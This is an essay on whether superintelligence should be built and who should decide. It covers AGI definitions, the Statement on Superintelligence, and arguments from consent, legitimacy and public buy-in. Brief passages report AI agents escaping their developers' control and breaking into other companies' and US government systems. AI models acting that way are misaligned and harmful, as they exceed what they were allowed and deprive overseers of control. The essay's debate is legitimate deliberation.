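# Should superintelligence be built? Public deliberation and the role of non-technical disciplines

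## The question and the calls for a wider debate

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all intellectual tasks. No company has built it yet, but several of those that train the most capable AI models intend to, and some of their leaders expect to reach the last milestone before it within a few years. Whether they should go ahead is partly an engineering question, since a lot depends on whether people could control such a system. It also depends on what people want their lives and societies to be like, and on who has the right to take a risk on everyone's behalf. Computer scientists have no special training in the last two questions, and many people, including some inside the companies, have called for a debate that includes philosophers, social scientists, clergy and the general public.

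### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about superintelligence years before the present race to build it. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines it as any intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either. They can do things no individual can, but Bostrom thought they were too loosely joined to count as one intellect and were weak in many fields.

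Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, a nearer milestone than superintelligence. People disagree about what exactly counts as AGI. In *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company who helped to popularise the term, distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive things people typically can do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole human range, up to inventing new theories in physics. To check for minimal AGI, Legg would first test the system on a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known. A team with access to the system's internals would then have a month or two to look for any ordinary mental task it fails, and a single failure would disqualify it. Legg has no comparable test for superintelligence, and admitted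 that every definition of it he had come up with had significant problems.

Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, sets a higher bar for AGI than Legg's minimum. He wants a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought, and has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a test in which testers would give a system only the science known before 1901 and see whether it arrives, unprompted, at what Einstein published in 1905.

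These differences matter when reading the forecasts. Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, a date he has held to since 2009, and expects full AGI three to six years after that. In October 2026 Hassabis shortened his forecast to two or three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis's AGI seems similar to Legg's full AGI, so two founders of the same laboratory seem to differ by several years, although Legg was speaking ten months earlier. 程 joked that the AGI "next door" had already arrived the month before, and suggested that Hassabis must have a different AGI in mind.

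Legg bases his case for expecting AI to advance beyond AGI on hardware. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and its signals fire at one or two hundred cycles a second and travel at roughly 30 metres a second. A data centre can draw 200 megawatts, switch ten billion times a second and send signals at the speed of light, a difference of six to eight orders of magnitude on each measure. This is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the upper limit, but a weaker reason to think that engineers will soon know how to use the extra capacity. Legg also acknowledges that sheer computational difficulty may keep machines close to human level on some tasks.

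Public deliberation means discussion in which ordinary people weigh information and reasons before they reach a view. An opinion poll records people's views without that step. Organisers often work with a mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to mirror a population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give its members briefing material, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again to see how their views have changed.

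### Whether, when and how

Much of the argument about superintelligence mixes three separate questions: whether anybody should build it, when, and how. The question of when covers how fast to go and what has to be in place beforehand. The question of how covers the system's values, its safeguards and the sharing of any wealth it produces. A person can think that superintelligence would be good in a hundred years but disastrous in five, or have detailed views on what values it should have while hoping that nobody ever builds it.

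Bostrom's 2003 paper already covers two of the three questions. It discusses what motivations designers ought to give a superintelligence ("how") and weighs the costs and benefits of speeding up or slowing down its development ("when").

In his interview, Legg asks whether humanity will move from AGI to superintelligence "quickly, slowly, never", and calls this a really important thing for humanity to think about. He treats it as something to predict rather than decide, and he predicts that it will happen. He then reasons that if worldwide competition makes the development impossible to stop, people should think hard about making a superintelligence "super ethical". This leaves open how to build superintelligence but no longer whether to build it. His conclusion follows if the development can't be stopped, but that premise is a claim about what governments and companies can agree on, and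 DeepMind is one of the companies competing.

Confusing "how" questions with the question of whether to build superintelligence causes practical problems. When someone helps a company with a "how" question, outsiders may easily mistake the help for an endorsement of the project. And an expert panel that is asked only "how" questions will never report that superintelligence shouldn't be built.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

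The best-known attempt to put the question of whether to build superintelligence on the public agenda is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, an American nonprofit that has campaigned on the risks of powerful technologies since 2014, released it on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in". Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it for reasons unrelated to safety. The statement names no body to judge either condition, and what would count as buy-in is disputed.

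The definition of superintelligence also varies. The preamble to the Statement describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, sets the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks. A ban based on the looser definition would apply much sooner.

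The signatories were unusually varied. The scientists included the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Prince Harry. Hardin names no head of a frontier AI company among the signatories.

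The Statement had over 800 signatures on its first day, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and almost 65,000 by the end of October, according to the Future of Life Institute's monthly newsletter. The Statement's own site has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The highest count, 134,015, appears undated on the institute's list of open letters. People who sign a petition have selected themselves, so the total measures reach and organisation rather than the views of the public at large, which is presumably why the institute published an opinion poll on the same day as the Statement.

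Two appeals in 2023 preceded the 2025 Statement. In March the same institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis all signed that sentence, which committed them to no particular action. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 Statement, places it between the two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. It is more prescriptive than the extinction sentence but much narrower than the pause letter, because it applies only to work that might plausibly produce a superintelligence. The pause letter also set a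 time frame, as the Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter, whereas the prohibition would last until two tests are met.

Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst, was the sharpest early critic. On Mowshowitz's account, Ball argued that any workable version of the ban would need a global organisation with practically unchecked power, which people who liked the sentence would not like. He also objected to the phrase "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would continue under it, and claimed he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said "never". The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a bare statement of values lets people discover that others share them, and that detailed plans can follow. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that campaigners rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

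The replies seem good enough as a defence of signing a short text, but they answer Ball's point about research less well. If scientists can reach consensus on safety only by studying systems quite close to the prohibited kind, a strict ban could prevent the research needed to lift it. The ban would then become permanent, which most signatories did not ask for. Russell described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense. Ball saw the same sentence as a threat to existing research, which suggests that its wording leaves a lot open to interpretation.

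### Who has asked for the other disciplines, and for what

Hassabis has called for a wider debate most often. The essay *AGI - We Need Philosophy* collects several of his appeals, including "We need some great philosophers or social scientists to be involved". Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) summarises a January 2026 Bloomberg interview in which he proposed an international institution for the final steps towards AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Philosophers, social scientists and economists would work there alongside the engineers on what humanity wants from the technology. Hassabis also said that "some new great philosophers" would have to help people find purpose once work no longer provided it.

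"What do we want from this?" is a wider question than "How do we make it safe?", and in principle the answer could be that we do not want it. But the institution's job would be to finish AGI, so a philosopher on its staff who concluded that nobody should finish it would be at odds with its purpose.

Legg told the vice-chancellors of the Russell Group, an association of leading British universities, that AGI would be here in ten years and that "every faculty and every department" should work out what it means for their subject, from law and medicine to education. He added that the question of what a good future with such machines looks like involves philosophy, economics, psychology and ethics. He complained that many scholars treat AI as an amusing tool and judge it by what it could do a year ago. Legg was asking for help in adapting to AGI, which he expects to arrive.

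In September 2026 the company launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. In its introduction, Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika of Google write that interdisciplinary thinking is urgently needed as AGI approaches. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes the institute as a forum for researchers from inside and outside the company. One of its first essays reviews eleven economic policies for coping with disruption. In another, the philosopher Stephen Cave comes closer to the question of whether superintelligence should be built. He starts from the premise that if AGI is to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want.

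Other companies have asked for narrower, more practical help. Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?* mentions that Anthropic consulted theologians and ethicists about the behaviour of its model Claude, then discusses how chatbots should handle questions about grief, family, sexuality and belief. Economists have organised themselves, and beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports a statement on AI and jobs by more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates, with executives of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signers.

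Campaigners have done most of the asking about whether superintelligence should be built. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK," said Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, when the Statement came out. Bengio wanted the public to have a much stronger say. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous, and Harari thought it "completely unnecessary". Churches and trade unions joined as organisations a few months later, when the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI.

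Harari has also appeared in an industry publication. In November 2026 he discussed a future of vastly greater intelligence with Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), published in Microsoft's The Humanist Review. Companies mostly want scholars from outside the field to advise on a project already under way, while campaigners mostly want their support for a conclusion already reached. Hardly anyone on this record has asked historians, sociologists or theologians to examine whether superintelligence should exist without deciding the answer in advance.

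### The main positions

The Statement's signatories would prohibit superintelligence until their conditions are met. Some people who share this demand hold a much darker view than the Statement requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), believe that superhuman AI would kill everybody, no matter which company or country builds it first. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to AI agents that escaped their developers' control in the summer of 2026 and broke into other companies' systems. People who don't expect everyone to die can still support a prohibition if they think that the risk is substantial, that it cannot be undone, and that the people exposed to it have not agreed to it.

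Others want to slow down without ruling anything out. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, from a group of popular video creators, calls for a "global slowdown through international agreements". A slowdown would give safety research, law and public understanding time to catch up. But extra time only helps if somebody uses it, and a slowdown with no stated conditions has no obvious point at which anyone must decide whether to go on.

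The case for proceeding begins with the benefits. Legg foresees a possible "golden age" of new medicines and less drudgery, and Amodei, in a World Economic Forum podcast, spoke of curing cancer and eradicating tropical diseases, but also of "immense and grave risks". Defenders of proceeding add that a ban would be either unenforceable or tyrannical, and that lawmakers do not yet understand what they would be regulating. Hassabis considers bad regulation worse than none. The Statement's signatories want public acceptance first, but Hassabis, by 程's account, expects it to follow the technology, with fear of AI fading once AI cures serious diseases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls colleagues there saying, "We need to sell the public on AGI".

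A last group thinks the whole argument is about the wrong thing. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, so "general" intelligence is a poor goal, and researchers should aim for systems that learn new tasks fast. Its proposed replacement for AGI is still superhuman. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is more hostile. It treats AGI as a vague promise that people constantly confuse with related ideas such as superintelligence, but that has nonetheless helped to raise tens of billions of dollars. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, attacks the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only its makers can keep humanity safe from it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that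 the word "superhuman" erases what matters most about being human.

These critics have a point about the vocabulary, as Legg's trouble with his own definitions confirms, but the decision about whether to build superintelligence remains. A company can build a system that outperforms people at research, persuasion and strategy whether or not "general" is a good word for it, and a legislature that wanted to forbid such a system could name each of those abilities.

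## Arguments over who should decide

Whether superintelligence should be built is a separate question from who should decide. A person can be sure that it would be a disaster and still think that the decision belongs to the companies. *Who Should Decide?* (2024), a chapter on democratic theory, distinguishes between who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should choose. If Marc wants to give money to charity, the choice is his because the money is his, even if he picks a badly run charity. Similarly, showing that the public would choose badly about superintelligence is not enough to show that the choice belongs to somebody else.

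The arguments for giving the public a say rest on several grounds, so an objection that seriously weakens one may not affect the others.

### A voice for everyone affected

The simplest argument applies what political theorists call the all-affected principle:

- Premise: People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives.
- Premise: The decision to build superintelligence would significantly affect nearly everyone's life.
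- Conclusion: Nearly everyone should have a say in whether to build it.

The all-affected principle holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it, and Fung and Gray (2024) observe in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people find it appealing because it is simple. Warren (2017) justifies the principle in *The All Affected Interests Principle* on the grounds that people without a say are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. *The Right to AI* (2025) already applies it to ordinary systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place. If people have a claim to be heard about a loan algorithm, they surely have one about a superintelligence that could transform or end their working lives.

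The principle does not hold in every case, though. *Who Should Decide?* borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which rejected suitors may care enormously whom someone marries but get no vote on it. Job candidates don't vote on whom a university hires either. Defenders usually reply that the principle applies only where no individual or group right already settles the matter. The dispute is then over whether a company has a right to build superintelligence in anything like the way a person has a right to choose a spouse.

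The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, comes close to claiming such a right in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), which appeals to America's "tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate". That tradition is a good reason to leave theorists alone, but a weaker reason to let a company build something that could endanger people who have no connection with it. Governments already require permission to build a nuclear reactor or sell a new drug.

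The principle may be about how to decide rather than who decides. *Who Should Decide?* finds it more plausible, though still not always right, as a demand that decision makers consider everybody's interests. A company could do that without consulting anyone, and its leaders would probably say that they already do. *Proximity Principle Adieu*, from the same collection, adds that the principle identifies who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting, but not which matters those are. The affected-interests argument therefore needs a further reason why people should decide about superintelligence collectively.

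Most of the people whose lives superintelligence would change live outside the countries where the leading companies work, so a vote by Americans alone would leave out most of those with a claim to a say. Future generations also have a stake but can't take part, although Arrhenius notes in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* that proxies could represent them. The proxies might well disagree, since one could speak for people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and another for those who would grow up without cures that superintelligence might have found.

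The all-affected principle also covers the people who would gain from going faster. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) responded that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance research and lower costs for families. A patient with a fatal disease has as strong an interest in the decision as anybody, and philosophers have tried to estimate how many such patients would die because of a delay. Anyone who uses the principle to argue against the companies therefore has to accept that these patients get a voice too. But they don't get the final word, and neither do the people who fear that superintelligence threatens their lives.

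Campaigners also reply that most of the benefits don't require superintelligence. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that "Tool AI", meaning powerful systems that never combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, could still transform medicine and science. ITIF's own list concerns "more capable AI systems", a much wider category than superintelligence. This considerably weakens the case from benefits but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows which cures Tool AI couldn't deliver.

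### Consent to a grave risk

An argument from consent starts from danger instead of influence:

- Premise: Nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent.
- Premise: Building superintelligence would expose everybody to a serious risk of death.
- Premise: Most people have not consented.
- Conclusion: Nobody may build superintelligence unless that changes.

ITIF rejects the claim about danger. Its president, Daniel Castro, wrote in December 2025 that calls for a ban rest on speculation, and ITIF described present systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". Later events have undermined that description. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed its agents had broken into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A break-in is far less serious than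 a mass killing. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Amodei's figure is a guess, since nobody has measured this probability. Still, the argument needs only a serious risk, and Amodei concedes that there is one even though he leads a company developing the technology.

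The standard objection to requiring universal consent is that it would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk points out that any resident could veto anyone else's driving through town, which would create "a society of stalemates". Under the same rule, one objector among eight billion people could stop superintelligence, but could also stop every new power station.

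Some philosophers replace actual consent with the consent people would give in an imaginary situation where they don't know what position they will occupy in society. John Rawls thought people in this situation would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi, who assumed they knew the odds of landing in each position, thought they would choose the highest average. Suppose that life without superintelligence is worth 100 to everyone, and that building it brings a 90 per cent chance of a life worth 200 and a 10 per cent chance of death, worth 0. Under Harsanyi's rule, building is worth 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 0 = 180, so people would build. If we extend Rawls's rule from social positions to outcomes, they would compare the worst outcomes, 0 and 100, and refuse. The method can therefore give opposite answers to people who agree on every fact, and according to the encyclopedia entry,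 it is doubtful that it helps at all with real risks. It also doesn't show that anyone has actually agreed to take them.

The entry suggests a better solution, drawing on the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but other considerations, such as a fair exchange, can override it. You may endanger me by driving because I may do the same to you, and we both benefit from a world with cars. In this view, a risk is acceptable if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person who bears it.

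Cars pass this test easily, but it isn't clear that superintelligence, as companies are now pursuing it, does. The staff of a laboratory in San Francisco may endanger a farmer in Malawi who poses no comparable danger to them and has no assurance of a share in the proceeds. In *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, one signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence gives this as the reason for signing, saying that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't".

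Companies could not afford to pay everyone to accept the risk of superintelligence. The encyclopedia describes a method from the economist Thomas Schelling that infers the value of a life from the payment people accept for a small danger. In its example, a person would take a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $400. A 10 per cent risk is a thousand times larger, so at the same rate each person would receive $400,000. That comes to about $3,200 trillion for eight billion people. Aguirre puts the world's annual economic output at $100 trillion. The true price would be higher still, because people who accept $400 for a tiny risk usually want far more than a thousand times as much for a large one. A believer in the technology might answer that superintelligence would create enough wealth to compensate those who survived.

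So the veto objection works against a demand for unanimity, but it doesn't rule out a weaker demand for fair terms and some collective way of accepting them. A vote is an obvious way to accept them, but it isn't strictly consent, because the majority binds people who voted no. If the losers ought to accept the result, the reason must concern how people may legitimately govern one another.

### Power and its justification

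The next argument is about power, and would apply even if the risk of death were small:

- Premise: Power over people is legitimate only if its holders can justify it to those people as equals.
- Premise: Whoever decides to build superintelligence exercises great power over everyone else.
- Premise: The companies have not justified this power to everyone else.
- Conclusion: Their decision to build superintelligence is not legitimate.

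Philosophers disagree about what counts as justification, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares several of their theories. For John Rawls, those who hold power must offer reasons that all reasonable citizens could follow and accept. Jürgen Habermas asks whether a rule came out of discussion among free and equal citizens. Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way those people can see for themselves.

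A company that justified building superintelligence by promising to cure cancer would be offering the kind of reason Rawls has in mind. If it added that its engineers judged the danger acceptable on evidence it couldn't publish, it would be asking citizens to trust it, and they would have no way to weigh the promised cure against the danger. Publishing all the evidence would still not satisfy Habermas, because nobody outside the company would have taken part in the decision. Christiano's standard would be even harder to meet while a few people choose for billions who have no comparable power over them.

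Rost considers a later stage, in which a superintelligence holds authority over people. Rost tests this arrangement on six dimensions, including accountability and the possibility of shutting the system down, and finds structural failures on four. Two problems seem to need new political theory. One is how a ruler could justify itself to people who can't follow its reasoning. The other comes from Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, by which even a kind master makes you unfree if you have no effective control over what the master may do to you. A critic could say that tests designed for human rulers were bound to fail a machine. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for central banks and algorithmic sentencing. This shows that the tests can distinguish between cases, but it doesn't quite show that any superintelligence could have passed.

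People could build a superintelligence without giving it authority. But if there is a serious chance that it would end up with authority anyway, the decision to build it may be the last one that people can justify to each other in terms they all understand. That seems to me a stronger reason to involve the public than how much influence the companies have now.

The usual objection to letting the public decide is that it doesn't know enough, and technical authors on AI are more inclined than other scholars to leave such decisions to experts. Plato compared the citizen to a sick man who must go to the physician, and the philosopher Jason Brennan has argued more recently that incompetent voters should have less power. David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy": you may know better than I do what I should do, but that doesn't make you my boss. Medicine itself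 no longer follows Plato, since informed consent lets a single patient refuse a treatment that many expert physicians recommend, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out.

The medical comparison is good but incomplete. A patient who refuses treatment mostly harms himself, whereas a badly informed electorate can harm other people, as Brennan complains. Estlund shows that knowledge alone doesn't give someone a right to rule, but this doesn't mean that ignorance never matters.

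A common defence of voters' judgment is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance. But if each voter has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority has about a 2 per cent chance. The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which they don't if they are all influenced by the same film or advertisement. The political theorist Hélène Landemore instead argues that a diverse group that deliberates can outperform individual experts. Her argument supports briefing and discussion before a vote more than a snap poll.

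The competence objection applies to only part of the decision. Most people can't judge whether a method for controlling a superintelligence would work, and the Statement leaves that to scientists. But a degree in computer science doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger a cure for cancer is worth. O'Sullivan sees a "democratic deficit" in treating AI as too arcane for ordinary people. The objection justifies dividing the decision, with scientists reporting on the risk and the public judging whether to take it, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole decision to AI developers.

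### Private companies and public authority

The remaining argument is about the companies in particular:

- Premise: A decision that could reshape or endanger whole societies needs authority from a public body.
- Premise: Whether to build superintelligence is such a decision.
- Premise: No public body has given the companies this authority.
- Conclusion: The companies are not entitled to make the decision by themselves.

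The legal scholar Gilad Abiri has developed the point in most detail. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examines the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values and behaviour it intends for its model Claude. Abiri admires the document but sees in it a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to determine the principles by which AI behaves. Although Anthropic was open about its choices, Abiri argues that publishing the document neither authorised the company to make them nor made it accountable to the people who have to live with them.

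Abiri writes about how a model should behave, not about whether anyone should build superintelligence. The argument also applies to that second question, and is probably stronger there, because a company can revise a constitution next year but may not be able to reverse a decision to build superintelligence.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, for the widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. A company could in principle create that belief with good advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo remembers OpenAI staff talking about the need to "sell the public on AGI", which by this definition would be a way to become legitimate. Rawls and Habermas would not accept this, since a successful sales campaign is neither a justification nor a discussion among equals. Abiri also doubts that companies can make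 themselves legitimate alone. Facebook's owner, Meta, set up a court-like Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. Abiri thinks such bodies can improve how a company uses its power but do not explain why the company should have it.

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of acting unilaterally and "without the consent of the people". Amodei wrote in November 2026 that a constant theme of his essays is the need for "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody had voted to replace people with machines, and that nobody would. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by AI companies' chief executives, finds that the essays present AGI as a private achievement so important that private firms are entitled to govern it. The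 study notes that public money paid for much of the underlying technology, including the internet and the early research behind today's AI.

The charge of tyranny is justified only if superintelligence is more like a constitution or a war than a new telephone, because the companies sell products to willing customers and the public doesn't vote on most inventions. Given their own forecasts, the companies would find it hard to deny that superintelligence is more like a constitution or a war.

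A more practical objection is that elected governments already have the authority to stop the companies and have chosen not to. Congress, for example, could pass a ban. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen reports that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. One could read the commitment as the authorisation that Abiri finds missing.

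This would be a weak mandate. According to Görgen, the commitment covers internal controls, and a government that lets companies police themselves has not decided that they should build superintelligence. Trump also answers only to American voters, while governments in the Global South, as Görgen puts it, watch from the sidelines. It is also unclear whether a legislature's silence means approval, since members may not have got round to the question or may fear losing a race with China.

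Still, the objection has some force against people who demand a special public process. *Who Should Decide?* treats democracy as a family of institutions justified by their protection of values such as equality, security and basic rights. On that view, an ordinary legislature might be enough if it debated superintelligence openly and voted on it. Abiri also wants legislatures and treaties to settle questions of this size. The existence of elected governments supports letting them decide, but it hardly justifies the companies carrying on until they do.

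### What would count as "strong public buy-in"?

The Future of Life Institute left "strong public buy-in" undefined. Its announcement, by Hardin, says superintelligence "sorely lacks" buy-in "according to a new poll", which suggests that a poll could also show that buy-in exists. Others have more than a poll in mind. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, and *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, by a signatory, refers to global consensus.

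An imagined case shows how much depends on the choice. Scientists have agreed that superintelligence would be safe, and three countries of equal size must decide whether to lift a ban. In country A, home to the leading companies, 54 per cent of adults want to go ahead, 36 per cent are against and 10 per cent are undecided. Support is 65 per cent in country B and 35 per cent in country C.

Country A elects its legislature from 100 equal districts. In 70 of them, 60 per cent of adults are in favour and 30 per cent are against. In the other 30, 40 per cent are in favour and 50 per cent are against. Each member votes with the larger side in their district. Opponents feel more strongly than supporters, so in a referendum four-fifths of opponents would vote, compared with half of supporters and none of the undecided.

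| Test | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poll in A, simple majority | 54% in favour | Pass |
| Poll in A, 60% of all adults | 54% in favour | Fail |
| Poll in A, 60% of adults with a view | 54 out of 90, or 60% | Pass |
| Vote in A's legislature | 70 to 30 | Pass |
| Referendum in A | 27 to 28.8 per 100 adults, or 48% in favour | Fail |
| Majority of all three populations | 51% in favour | Pass |
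| Agreement between the governments of A and B | Both in favour | Pass |
| Agreement among all three governments | C refuses | Fail |

Each person's views are the same in every row. The poll gives a passing preference the same weight as a deep conviction. The referendum reflects strength of conviction, but only because less committed people don't vote. In the legislature, a modest lead among voters becomes a large majority of seats because of where the supporters live. A real legislature would add further distortions, since voters also choose members for their views on other issues, such as taxes and hospitals.

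Which countries decide matters just as much. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. Agreement to a ban would be much easier to get than agreement to lift one, because every state has an interest in not being destroyed, but not every state would own the superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition against superintelligence and be the first members of an Executive Council in charge of the agreement. They want to limit the number of parties needed to modify the agreement so that it stays flexible. This is a sensible way to run a treaty, but it could allow two governments to decide for everyone else.

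When opinion is evenly divided, whoever sets the default decides the outcome. Suppose 45 per cent want to build superintelligence, 45 per cent are against and 10 per cent are undecided. Under the Statement, the ban stays because going ahead lacks a majority. Where no ban exists, the companies continue because a ban also lacks a majority.

The arguments for a public say support different tests. If the concern is that everybody affected should have a voice, the majority of all three populations looks about right. If the concern is that people should consent to a risk of death, 51 per cent is far too low, and C's refusal counts heavily. Those who want power justified among equals would care less about the percentage than about whether a real debate came before the vote. "Strong public buy-in" is compatible with all of these tests, which helped the Statement attract such varied signatories but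 leaves anyone who has to decide whether the condition is met without guidance.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes a prohibition enforced by a new federal agency, with advice from a board of AI experts. The summary includes no test of public opinion. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, calls the ban permanent, so the bill needs no condition for lifting it. An earlier Sanders bill, introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026), would halt the construction of data centres until Congress enacts legislation that safeguards the public from AI. People could disagree about whether a given law safeguards the public, but they could check whether Congress had passed it.

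### Would the ban be permanent?

A common complaint about the Statement is that nobody could ever meet its conditions. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* (2026), a guide for student debaters, gives the fullest version. It raises the worry that a ban would prevent the research needed to lift it, and adds that the public judges by its values and fears as well as by data. Public opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, for example, has lasted for decades despite scientific assurances. The guide concludes that the Statement's criteria seem cautious but amount to a permanent ban. A reader of Mowshowitz's commentary asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met such conditions.

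The scientific half of the complaint relies on too strict a standard. The Statement requires broad consensus, not proof, and Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other dangerous things. Scientists might reach a consensus through theory and work on weaker systems, but they might also fail, since a method that controls a weaker system may not control a much stronger one.

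People mostly accepted fire and mobile phones individually, by using them. Someone who disliked mobile phones could do without one, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence in that way. Its builders would therefore need some form of collective acceptance, which earlier inventors usually did not need.

Poll results put a rough limit on how demanding the condition can be. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. If they all held to that view, support could reach at most 70 per cent, enough for a two-thirds majority but not a three-quarters one. People do change their minds, especially about things that don't exist yet, but a threshold of 80 or 90 per cent would in effect be a permanent ban.

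A ban that lasted because the public kept opposing superintelligence would be working properly. DebateUS complains that supporters could lift the ban only by winning an argument about whether superintelligence is desirable at all, but people who want a public decision want that argument. A later legislature can also repeal a law with conditions attached, even if nobody has met the conditions. A treaty is harder to escape, but governments do withdraw from treaties.

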